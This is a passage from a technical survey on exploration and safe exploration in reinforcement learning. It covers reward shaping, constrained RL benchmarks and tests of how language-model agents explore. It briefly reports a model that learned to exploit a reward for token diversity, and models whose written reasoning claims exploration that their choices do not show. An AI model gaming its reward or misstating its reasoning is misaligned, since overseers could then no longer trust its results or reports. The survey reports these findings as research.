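Most exploration bonuses are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. They also depend on the agent's history, whereas Φ(s) depends only on the current state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta et al., 2024) extends potential-based shaping to such bonuses with a method called PBIM. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting. For example, if the bonuses are 1, 0.7 and 0.6 and there is no discounting, PBIM subtracts 2.3 at the last step.

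Forbes and colleagues prove that subtracting the bonuses at the end of the episode preserves the best policies if no bonus depends on the agent's future actions, a condition that rules out empowerment. The bonuses can still encourage exploration because the agent takes time to learn about the subtraction. An agent that planned perfectly would have no reason to pursue the bonuses.

The agent can also learn to avoid the places where episodes finish, such as the goal, because of the large negative reward at the end. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, which keeps the final correction near zero on average.

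Forbes and colleagues tested both versions of PBIM on the cliff grid with a bonus for prediction errors. Agents with either the ordinary bonus or the unnormalised PBIM bonus did not learn to reach the goal. With normalised PBIM, agents earned the same average return as agents with no bonus. The grid is small enough to solve without a bonus, so this result shows only that normalised PBIM removed the harm the bonus caused.

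Normalised PBIM also helped in one setting of DoorKey, a task in which the agent must find a key and open a door. Agents using it learned the task in 1.67 million steps, compared with 2.88 million for the ordinary bonus, and then took shorter routes. Agents with no bonus never learned the task. With a smaller bonus and a lower γ, the ordinary bonus was slightly faster, at 1.46 million steps compared with 1.67 million for normalised PBIM.

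Later work lets the designer choose when to take back each bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that every valid scheme of this kind is equivalent to some potential-based reward. One valid scheme cancels each bonus immediately, which preserves the best policy but does not encourage exploration. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews rewards that change during training and considers it unresolved how their speed of change relates to stable learning.

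### What a dense reward pays for

A dense reward helps only if it reinforces something the agent needs to learn. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, by Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, tested this in August 2026 with a maze called MysteryPath. The agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent can succeed by remembering where it went wrong.

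The researchers compared four rewards:

- **Sparse** pays 1 for reaching the goal.
- **Aligned** also pays 0.1 for new progress along the path.
- **Distractor** also pays a tiny amount for returning to familiar cells.
- **Penalty** pays 1 for reaching the goal but deducts 1/128 for each step off the path.

The best policy is the same under the sparse, distractor and penalty rewards. The table gives the success rates of agents with two types of memory network, with and without the episodic bonus E3B, averaged over ten training runs:

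| Reward | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet with E3B | GatedDeltaNet, no bonus | GatedDeltaNet with E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 16% | 56% | 17% | 63% |
| Aligned | 75% | 61% | 67% | 65% |
| Distractor | 7% | 55% | 2% | 62% |
| Penalty | 0% | 55% | 0% | 58% |

The aligned and distractor rewards were equally dense but had opposite effects. The aligned reward made the exploration bonus unnecessary and, for RetNet, harmful. Agents did worse with the distractor reward than with the sparse one unless they also had a bonus. Exploration alone was not enough, since E3B barely helped agents with weaker memory networks and cut the success rate of agents with no memory from 6% to almost zero.

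#### How a small penalty stops exploration

Without a bonus, all six types of agent ended with a success rate of zero, even though the penalty for stepping off the path was less than a hundredth of the reward for success and an agent that had learned the path would never incur it. Until an agent finds the goal, it receives only penalties for stepping off the path, which it can avoid by staying on safe cells. Late in training, the typical agent never left the safe cells and used all 128 steps of the episode.

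These agents still chose their actions very randomly, but only among safe moves. A researcher who measured policy entropy would have missed that they had stopped exploring, and a low failure rate would also have been misleading.

Either of two bonuses, E3B or NovelD, got the agents with good memories moving again. Per step, the E3B bonus was about 2.6 times the size of the penalty, and the NovelD bonus was only 0.3 times. GatedDeltaNet succeeded in nearly 60% of episodes with either one, so a bonus can end the inaction even when it is smaller than the penalty.

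A similar penalty had no such effect in a second maze, where the agent has to remember an object and choose the matching side of a junction. Malegaonkar and colleagues explain that this maze has no equivalent state where the agent can avoid all penalties. A guess at the junction is also right half the time, so agents can find the reward without exploring much. All these results come from small grids and one learning algorithm.

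### Exploration without a bonus

An agent may not need a bonus to explore if exploring helps it earn more reward later. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions for exploration to emerge from reward-seeking alone. The task must repeat so that information stays useful, the agent must remember earlier episodes, and training must credit the agent's actions for rewards that come in later episodes.

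The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action. It always took the action with the highest estimate. It faced the same task for an average of n episodes before the task changed. One task was a choice among three slot machines. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid with holes, where the agent earns more by reaching the goal sooner. In the results below, a random agent scores 0 and an agent that already knows the best policy scores 1. Memory is the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that the model can use.

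| Condition | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| n = 30, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| n = 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| n = 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The agent beat both ε-greedy choice (0.50) and Thompson sampling (0.61) on the slot machines when tasks repeated and it had enough memory. When tasks did not repeat, it did no better than random choice. The agent needed more memory on Frozen Lake because episodes there are longer.

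Credit for later episodes mattered less than expected. Without it, performance on the slot machines hardly changed, though the Frozen Lake score fell from 0.67 to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's value estimates vary with its recent history, almost as if drawn at random from a range of plausible values. This would resemble Thompson sampling, but they have not established that it explains the results.

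They also recorded visits in one Frozen Lake grid over ten trials. In the first three episodes of a task, the agent spent about 9% of its steps in holes and never reached the goal. From the eighth episode on, it spent about 0.2% of its steps in holes and regularly reached the goal. In some trials, the agent instead repeatedly walked into walls or stopped exploring once it had found the goal by luck.

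Rentschler and Roberts trained these agents on data from random actions and filled their memories with more random experience before each test. The experiment shows that an agent can learn when exploring will increase its reward, even without a bonus for exploring, but these agents learned this from experience that random actions produced.

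## What does safety cost in speed?

Safety can slow an agent in two ways. A safe route may take more moves, as the 15-move detour on the cliff grid does, and an agent that avoids danger while it learns may need more experience to find a good policy. Safety during training can also differ from safety afterward. An agent can have hundreds of accidents in training and none later, or train without an accident and then take a risky route because it never learned how likely an accident was.

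### Q-learning and SARSA on the cliff grid

Q-learning and SARSA are two standard rules for learning action values. They differ in a single term, but on the cliff grid that is enough to send agents along different routes. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate. SARSA makes the update

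Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

Q-learning therefore values the next state s′ as if the agent will always act greedily from then on, while SARSA also accounts for the agent's random moves. Under Q-learning, an accidental fall lowers only the estimate for stepping down, and the maximum over actions ignores that estimate. Under SARSA, that low estimate sometimes enters the update for the move into the cell above the cliff, which makes the cell look worse too.

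We can calculate how each route performs under Gymnasium's rules, in which a fall gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. We assume that rewards are not discounted and that the agent heads back to its route after a random step takes it off.

| Route | Return with ε = 0.1 | Falls per 100 trips | Return with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −52 | 35 | −13 |
| One row higher | −21 | 4 | −15 |
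| Top row | −22 | 3 | −17 |

Q-learning learns the route along the cliff edge, which is the best one for an agent that makes no random moves. While ε stays at 0.1, though, a Q-learning agent averages about −52. SARSA learns one of two safer routes, which average about −21 and −22. That gap is small enough that noisy estimates can leave a SARSA agent on either route. Most of the remaining falls on these routes happen at the start, where a random step to the right goes over the cliff.

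If we then stop training and set ε to zero, the ranking reverses. The Q-learning agent gets a return of −13 and never falls, while the SARSA agent still takes two or four extra moves per trip to avoid falls that can no longer happen. If SARSA keeps learning while ε slowly shrinks, it also switches to the route along the edge. We calculate that this route becomes better for SARSA once ε drops below about 0.8%.

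Q-learning ignores only the danger that comes from the agent's own exploration. On slippery ground, the agent can fall even when it makes a greedy move, so Q-learning accounts for those falls. With a 1% chance of a fall per move and a penalty of 100 per fall, it would learn the detour too.

### Limits on cost

Instead of setting a penalty for each fall, designers can use constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps harm in a separate cost signal and limits it:

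maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

Here J_r is the policy's average return, J_c is its average total cost per episode and b is the limit.

The Lagrangian method combines them into one objective,

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b)

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. The agent improves its policy at the current price. Meanwhile, a second rule raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit.

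Suppose that each move above the cliff on the slippery grid carries a 1% chance of falling, that a fall adds 1 to the cost but doesn't change the reward, and that the limit is an average of 0.05 falls per trip. If we ignore the steps that an early fall saves, the edge route returns −13 with an expected cost of 0.096, and the detour returns −15 with a cost of 0. The detour is better once λ exceeds about 21, which is also the penalty threshold for a step cost of 1. The best policy within the limit takes the edge on 52% of trips and returns −13.95 on average. It still falls on one trip in 20, because the limit applies only to the average cost.

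The method also permits accidents while λ is adjusting. If λ starts at zero and each update adds the excess cost, which is 0.046 on the edge, λ takes about 460 updates to reach 21, and the agent uses the edge the whole time. If λ starts at 30, the agent takes the detour immediately but stays off the edge for about 180 updates while λ falls. The starting value of λ therefore determines how much harm the agent does in training and how soon it finds the faster policy.

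### Measuring violations and learning speed

The cost rate is the total cost divided by the number of steps, so it includes all harm, even harm within the limit. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare agents over the whole of training.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks from June 2026, count only the excess. If researchers evaluate the agent T times during training and C_t is its average cost per episode at evaluation t, its cumulative violation is

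(1/T) Σ max(C_t − b, 0) / b

Suppose the limit is 25, and an agent's cost per episode is 75 for the first fifth of training and 5 after that. Its average cost of 19 looks acceptable, but its cumulative violation is 0.4 because later costs below the limit don't offset earlier costs above it. An agent with a cost of 24 in every episode has a cumulative violation of zero, so the strictness of the measure depends on the limit chosen.

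Tomilin and colleagues measure learning speed by reward efficiency, which is an agent's average return over training divided by the best final return of any constrained method on the same task. If the best final return is 100, an agent that earns nothing for the first half of training and 100 afterward scores 0.5. An agent that earns 60 throughout scores 0.6, although its final policy is worse.

Researchers also plot return against cost. A policy is on the return-cost frontier if no other policy beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. On our slippery grid, the frontier is the straight line between the edge route and the detour, and each percentage point of falls avoided lowers the return by about 0.21. The top row is not on the frontier because the detour is just as safe and two moves shorter.

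### Fast learners and violations in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues trained agents for 500 million steps on eight tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The agents incurred costs for touching hazards or exceeding a speed limit, for example. On the easiest level of each task, the researchers measured efficiency and violations for four methods, averaged over ten training runs:

- **P3O** increases a penalty on cost when the agent breaks the limit.
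- **PPOLag** is a Lagrangian method.
- **PPOPID** is a Lagrangian method that adjusts the price more responsively, to stop it from overshooting.
- **FOCOPS** restricts how far each update can change the policy while bounding the expected cost.

P3O had the highest average efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It also had the most violations on nearly every task where any method broke the cost limit. On Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated humanoid has to move forward without going too fast, P3O's cost above the limit averaged more than the limit itself.

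All four methods met the cost limit on Humanoid Velocity by the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout, and FOCOPS barely learned the task. A table of final costs would make the four look equally safe because it would omit the other three methods' earlier violations.

Faster learning did not always mean more violations, however. PPOPID violated the limit less than PPOLag on every task where either agent violated it, and on Humanoid Velocity and Point Circle it also learned more efficiently. At least some of PPOLag's violations were therefore unnecessary for learning at that speed. On two other tasks, even an agent that ignored costs finished within the limit, so the limit did not restrict any agent.

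Reward also fell faster as the limit tightened. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPOLag's limit from 25 to 15, its reward fell by much more than it rose when they raised the limit to 35. The loss can be small when the limit is loose. In one episode of Point Goal, where the agent travels between targets, an unconstrained agent cut through hazards and reached 33 targets, while a constrained agent went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

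### Caution about uncertain updates

An agent can also change how it learns from dangerous experience. Mani and colleagues' method, SHAPO, first finds a policy close to the current one but with worse estimated performance. It then computes an update that would improve the worse policy and applies that update to the current one. This makes the agent pessimistic about errors in its policy, which are most likely where it has little data.

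In a simplified case that Mani and colleagues analyse, the method gives more weight to rare actions that turn out badly. We calculate that, with their example setting, an action three standard deviations from the average changes the policy 30% more than usual if it turns out badly and 24% less if it turns out well.

The researchers added SHAPO to several existing methods on four robot tasks, with five training runs each. It improved return, cost or both in every task. They also varied the initial Lagrange multiplier in one method, and the version with SHAPO had a better combination of return and cost at every setting. This is evidence that SHAPO improved the trade-off between return and cost rather than only making agents more cautious. But the researchers tuned SHAPO's two settings and left the original methods' settings fixed, which may account for some of the gain.

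SHAPO also reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs. For Ant, a four-legged robot, it lowered the 95th percentile of cost per episode. For the two-legged Walker2d, the 95th percentile stayed near one, so Mani and colleagues reported an improvement at the 80th percentile instead. Each fall counts as one violation in these tasks, so Walker2d probably still fell in at least one episode in 20.

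### Starting from a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious policy that already meets the cost limit. Before each action, their method, SOOPER, adds three quantities:

1. the cost so far in the episode
2. the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy
3. a pessimism setting times the agent's uncertainty about that prediction.

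If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 6, the predicted cost is 2 and the uncertainty is 1.5. With a pessimism setting of 1, the total is 6 + 2 + (1 × 1.5) = 9.5, so the agent can continue exploring. With a setting of 2, the total is 6 + 2 + (2 × 1.5) = 11, so the cautious policy takes over.

Wendl and colleagues varied the level of pessimism in a task where an agent swings up a pole on a cart without leaving a permitted range. More pessimism kept the agent within that range more reliably, with little loss of performance. Less pessimism gave higher returns. They describe this as an inherent trade-off between pessimism and exploration, although the test covered only one task.

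SOOPER also comes with a proof that, under certain assumptions, it keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode with high probability. The assumptions include that the cautious policy it relies on is safe and that its model's uncertainty estimates cover the truth. SOOPER's learning curve leaves out the experience needed to produce the cautious policy beforehand, which in one experiment was 2 million recorded steps.

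A good starting policy can speed up learning as well as prevent harm. In a navigation task with the target halved in size, agents that learned from scratch failed to master it in 200 episodes, while SOOPER succeeded when it started from a policy for the larger target. On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its cautious starting policy while staying within the safety limit.

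### When is the trade-off real?

The trade-off between return and cost is real when no available policy improves both. We can check this on our slippery grid because we know every route and the probability of a fall. In most environments, researchers know only the best results so far, so a poor method can make safety seem to require giving up more return than it does.

For example, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) trains agents to infer what is unsafe from 40 human demonstrations, without ever receiving the cost signal. The table gives results for SafetyPointCircle2, in which an agent earns reward for circling but incurs costs for crossing a boundary. The baseline is SAC, which ignores safety, and SafeQIL is the paper's own method.

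| Agent | Reward | Cost | Cost reduction | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 58.8 | 392 | – | – |
| ICRL (second configuration) | 8.2 | 34 | 91% | 14% |
| SAC-GAIL | 11.9 | 34 | 91% | 20% |
| SafeQIL | 27.1 | 29 | 92% | 46% |
| VICRL | 26.3 | 5 | over 98% | 45% |
| Human players | 24.3 | 0 | 100% | 41% |

SafeQIL and VICRL show that an agent can cut the cost by 91% while giving up less than 80% of the reward, which ICRL and SAC-GAIL did not manage. The human players had no violations and earned 41% of SAC's reward, so complete safety requires giving up at most 59%. The loss could be smaller, because the players may not have played as well as possible.

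On SafetyCarPush2, an object-pushing task, SAC earned a reward of 1.5 with a cost of 245. The human players earned 7.5 with no cost, so a better policy would improve on SAC in both measures. SafeQIL's agents cut the cost to 57 but ended with a slightly negative reward. The apparent trade-off between reward and cost therefore came from the difficulty of learning the task.

Poor settings can have a similar effect. In CRAX's object-pushing task, P3O, PPOLag and PPOPID at first earned rewards between 25 and 34. Changing one general learning setting raised all three to about 81. Before this change, FOCOPS had looked better than all of them.

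Accepting more harm does not always increase reward. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) study tasks where the trained policy should have no safety violations, and assume that accidents during training do no damage. When they raised the cost limit of existing methods from 0 to 15, agents on the easier tasks became much less safe without earning substantially more reward.

Even with a better algorithm, an agent has to find out what is dangerous. On the cliff grid, an agent can step into the cliff from the start cell or from any of the ten cells directly above the cliff. An agent that begins with no information and learns about each cell separately has to fall once from each of these 11 cells to learn about them all. An agent that generalises from one cell to the next might need only one fall, and an agent with a map needs none. Without a map, demonstrations or a safe starting policy,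 an agent that must never fall has to avoid every unfamiliar step, including harmless ones.

### How many episodes does it take to show safety?

A test with no failures does not establish that the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails with probability p in each of n independent episodes, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the test at 95% confidence:

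p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 episodes without a failure, an agent's true failure rate could still be about 1%. Researchers need about 3,000 such episodes to rule out a rate above 0.1%. Papadopoulos and Vouros evaluated each trained agent in 40 episodes, and Tomilin and colleagues in 128. Even if an agent never failed in these evaluations, its true failure rate could be about 7% with 40 episodes and about 2% with 128.

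Comparing two agents takes more data. If their true failure rates are 1% and 2%, we calculate that researchers need about 2,300 episodes per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training episodes cannot count toward this total, because the policy was still changing when the agent collected them.

#### Seeds

Testing one policy, even over thousands of episodes, provides little evidence about the method that trained it, because another run with a different seed (the number that determines the random choices in training) may produce a much more dangerous policy. The same formula applies with training runs in place of episodes. If five runs all produce safe policies, the method could still produce an unsafe one up to 45% of the time. With ten safe runs, the upper limit is 26%.

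Tomilin and colleagues found that with two seeds, the 95% confidence interval around the average result extended about 90% of that average in either direction, compared with 40% for three seeds and 22% for five. Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

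On SafetyCarButton1, SafeQIL's cost over three seeds averaged 70, with a standard deviation of 73, compared with an average of 299 for SAC. Some SafeQIL runs were probably much safer than others, so an average reported without its spread can mislead.

#### Tails

Agents can also rank differently by average cost than by the share of episodes with a violation. On Swimmer Velocity, a task with a speed limit, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 0.87, while another method, CUP, had only 0.14. Yet 98% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violation, compared with 90% of CUP's. SB-TRPO's unsafe episodes averaged roughly 40 units of cost each, compared with 1.4 for CUP's.

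Which agent is safer depends on whether one large violation is worse than many small ones. If any violation is a disaster, the share of safe episodes matters most. If damage grows with cost, researchers also need a high percentile of cost or its CVaR, which would reveal SB-TRPO's rare, high-cost episodes.

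## How well do language-model agents explore?

A language-model agent acts by writing text that a program carries out, such as a search query, a command in a text game or an order for a laboratory test. The program returns the result as text. Most tests of exploration begin after the model's training has ended, so the agent can learn about its surroundings only from its context, the text currently available to it.

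Raw visit counts are almost useless for measuring exploration in such an agent. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) treat writing as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Each new token lengthens that text, so the model never returns to an earlier state within one answer. Even a model that writes the same sentence fifty times keeps reaching new states, just as adding a clock to the cliff grid made every cell look new.

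Wang and colleagues instead count distinct runs of n consecutive tokens. An eight-token answer that alternates between two words has eight raw states but only two distinct pairs. The count still depends heavily on answer length, with a correlation above 0.96 when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. During that training, the share of distinct runs fell as answers grew longer and more repetitive. Rewarding the count directly led the model to exploit the measure.

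Short runs of tokens also don't show whether an agent has tried anything new in its environment. Studies therefore count an agent's discoveries or distinct queries, or measure how it divides its trials between new options and repeats.

### Checkpoints found

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, define Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC) as

ECC = checkpoints found / checkpoints on the list

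The list of checkpoints comes from the environment's internal data and contains places, objects and possible actions. In a household game, the checkpoints might include a bedroom, a mug and opening a drawer. A program checks the record of the game for each one and counts an action only if the agent carried it out successfully.

Ye and colleagues placed agents in three text environments: a household, a simulated science laboratory and a crafting game. They gave the agents no task and told them to explore for up to 100 steps. Each agent then summarised what it had learned, and the researchers gave the summary to a fixed agent, Qwen3-4B, which attempted tasks in the same environment.

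| Explorer | Average ECC | Change in the fixed agent's success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Notes from the small models did more harm than good. But ECC did not predict how much harm they did at the low end, since Qwen3-4B's notes did less harm after training narrowed its exploration.

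GRPO training rewarded these models only for completing tasks. It raised Qwen3-4B's average success from 23% to 74% but cut its ECC by about a third. Some of the drop in ECC came from stopping early. In the science environment, the trained model stopped after an average of 43 steps instead of 88, and its coverage fell from 29.3% to 12.9%. In the household environment, it took more steps (36 instead of 19) but still found slightly less.

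In one recorded household session, a task-trained model stopped at its first step and wrote a summary from general knowledge. A model trained only on tasks may get a low ECC partly because the instruction to explore is unfamiliar.

Ye and colleagues reversed the narrowing by adding a reward for ECC, with one exploration run for every five task runs. In the household, agents trained this way found more checkpoints than task-only agents at every step budget tested. They also did better on tasks. With Qwen3-4B and no separate exploration phase, their average success was 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after task-only training and 48.7% after exploration-only training. With an exploration phase, the figures were 79.5%, 73.5% and 52.1%, respectively.

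The two kinds of training also led to different failures. When task-only agents failed, 63% of their actions were repeats, and they never recovered from an error. For agents that had also trained on exploration, 25% of actions were repeats and the recovery rate was 20%.

### Distinct queries

Training on tasks does not narrow every kind of search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They extended pass@k to pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use at most T rounds of search. If c of n recorded attempts succeed, the estimate is

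1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 64 attempts succeed, for example, the estimate is 3% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 32.

The second budget, T, matters for questions such as what nationality a film's director is. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so more attempts with one search each can't replace a second search.

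The researchers gave each model 64 attempts at 100 such questions, with up to five searches per attempt. The original model solved 77 at least once and the GRPO model solved 81. A third model, which had learned to imitate expert searches on the same training questions, solved 73. With one attempt per question, the original model scored 36.3% and the GRPO model scored 33.5%.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do, but the evidence for this is thin. The GRPO model solved five questions that the original model never solved, and failed on one that the original solved. We calculate that a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time if each of the six differences were a coin flip. A question that the original model answers correctly on 2% of attempts would also seem beyond its ability in 27% of tests with 64 attempts. The advantage over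 imitation is better supported. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the imitating model missed, and missed only one that the imitating model solved, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

The researchers also counted the distinct sequences of queries in each model's 64 attempts at a question. The average was 40.1 for the original model, 45.5 after GRPO and 14.7 after imitation. GRPO therefore preserved the variety of Qwen2.5-7B's searches in this test, although it nearly halved the same model's ECC in Ye and colleagues' test. The two measures can disagree because the sequence count compares many attempts at a task, while ECC measures how much an agent finds in a single session without a task, and an agent can vary its searches between attempts but still find little in each one.

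### Committing too early

An agent can also explore at first and then settle on an option too soon. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three problems with tempting second-best answers:

- **HillSearch:** find the highest point on a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow one.
- **TreeSearch:** find the best node in a tree where some branches start well but soon level off, while others start low and keep improving.
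- **MaxSatSearch:** set 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition on four variables that no other condition mentions.

The researchers compared language models with simple rules. In HillSearch, the rule spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point so far. The table gives the best value found in 48 queries as a share of the maximum, averaged over at least 40 runs:

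| Agent | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The simple rules also beat the other models tested, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. More reasoning did not help GPT-5 mini, but the researchers tested the full GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning.

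MaxSatSearch shows why small changes are a poor way to search. An agent that never satisfies the repeated condition can score at most 0.33. A random setting of the variables satisfies it one time in 16, so the simple rule has a 79% chance of satisfying it at least once in its 24 initial random guesses. When Qwen2.5-7B failed, it had changed only a few variables at a time, which gave it little chance of finding the right combination of four.

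Dividing the 48 queries among four separate runs and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's TreeSearch score from 0.63 to 0.94. A single run could have made all the same queries, so an ideal searcher would gain nothing from the split. GPT-5 gained because each new run gave it another chance to enter a good branch. The same split slightly lowered its score on MaxSatSearch.

Replacing the history with periodic summaries also helped. With six summaries, Qwen2.5-7B's HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. But the summaries included which parts of the range the model had not tried, so some of the exploration was not the model's own.

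*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents committed early to one option even when they had only two. An agent repeatedly chose which of two peers to give arithmetic questions to. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent could see each peer's record but didn't know these rates. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were each tested in 30 runs of 50 rounds.

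All three models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and keep choosing it, even when it was the worse one. In many runs, they chose the better peer either almost every time or almost never. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard rule that gives a bonus to rarely tried options, tried both peers and then mostly chose the better one.

The models stopped testing one of the peers after only a few results, which is stronger evidence of poor exploration than ending up with the worse peer. We calculate that even after 25 questions each, the better peer would have more correct answers only 72% of the time. Choosing the worse peer also had a small effect in this test, since doing so throughout loses an average of five correct answers out of 50.

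### New trials and repeats

When results are noisy, repeating a trial can be more useful than trying something new. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) measured how agents make this choice in Wellocate, a simulated search for a good protein. Each candidate is one of 160,000 four-letter strings, and only the best 7% work at all. The agent has 15 rounds of four measurements. Readings vary randomly around a candidate's true value, with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value. At the end, the agent picks one candidate and receives its true value as the score.

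Karim and Keon ran five models on an artificial landscape and on data from two real proteins, including GB1. The best candidate in each landscape has a value of 8.76. The re-testing share is the fraction of the agent's measurements that go to candidates it has already ordered.

| Agent | Re-testing, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Re-testing, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
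| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The simple rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses its other measurements on untried neighbours. Karim and Keon chose that number after seeing which worked best on each landscape, an advantage the language models did not have. On the artificial landscape, a second rule fitted a simple model to its readings, re-tested 38% of the time and picked a candidate worth 7.93. Compared with these two rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Opus 4.7 re-tested far too much, GPT-6.1 Sol slightly too much and Gemini 3.1 Pro too little.

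Karim and Keon divide each agent's shortfall into two parts:

exploration loss = best value available − best value measured

selection loss = best value measured − value of the final pick

On the artificial landscape, the three agents that re-tested heavily had exploration losses of 0.94 to 1.04, compared with 0.67 for the simple rule. They chose almost perfectly among the few candidates they had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the simple rule but had a selection loss of 0.38, compared with the rule's 0.23. In 78% of its campaigns, it had measured its final pick only once.

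The models that re-tested heavily still spent half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats when Karim and Keon made every reading exact, so noise alone does not explain the behavior. Giving these models a summary of past readings changed little, but giving them a list of ten untried candidates sharply reduced re-testing, which suggests that they had trouble coming up with new candidates. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign without the list. The values of their final picks rose by more than three points when they had it.

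Gemini 3.1 Pro's problem was harder to fix. When Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns and used the last round for re-tests, it recovered only about a quarter of its selection loss. But a low re-testing share is not always a fault. A small policy they trained by reinforcement learning on other artificial landscapes almost never re-tested, yet it picked better candidates than all five language models on the same campaigns.

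### Intending to explore

A model's written reasoning can make its exploration look broader than it is. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 chose experiments from seven existing datasets. Another language model scored their reasoning from 0 to 1 for how strongly they intended to explore.

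The models mentioned exploration in their reasoning 92% of the time, but they kept choosing experiments close to those already in their context. The intent score did not correlate with how rare the chosen options were or how far they differed from past experiments, and it correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered.

Akke and colleagues attribute this to a lack of ability, because the models' choices generally matched the beliefs in their reasoning. An explicit instruction to explore made no difference. Giving the agent a statistical tool that estimated each option's uncertainty made all three correlations positive. The correlations became stronger when the researchers removed past results from the context, so that the agent could use those results only through the tool.

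However, more exploration did not clearly improve performance. Removing the history had mixed effects, and Akke and colleagues suggest that searching near past experiments may work better on some datasets. Their intent scores also rely on another model's reading of the reasoning, and that reasoning may not show what determined a choice.

### ARC-AGI-3 and economy of action

The strongest models of late 2026 perform far better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so an agent can finish a game and still lose points for wasted moves.

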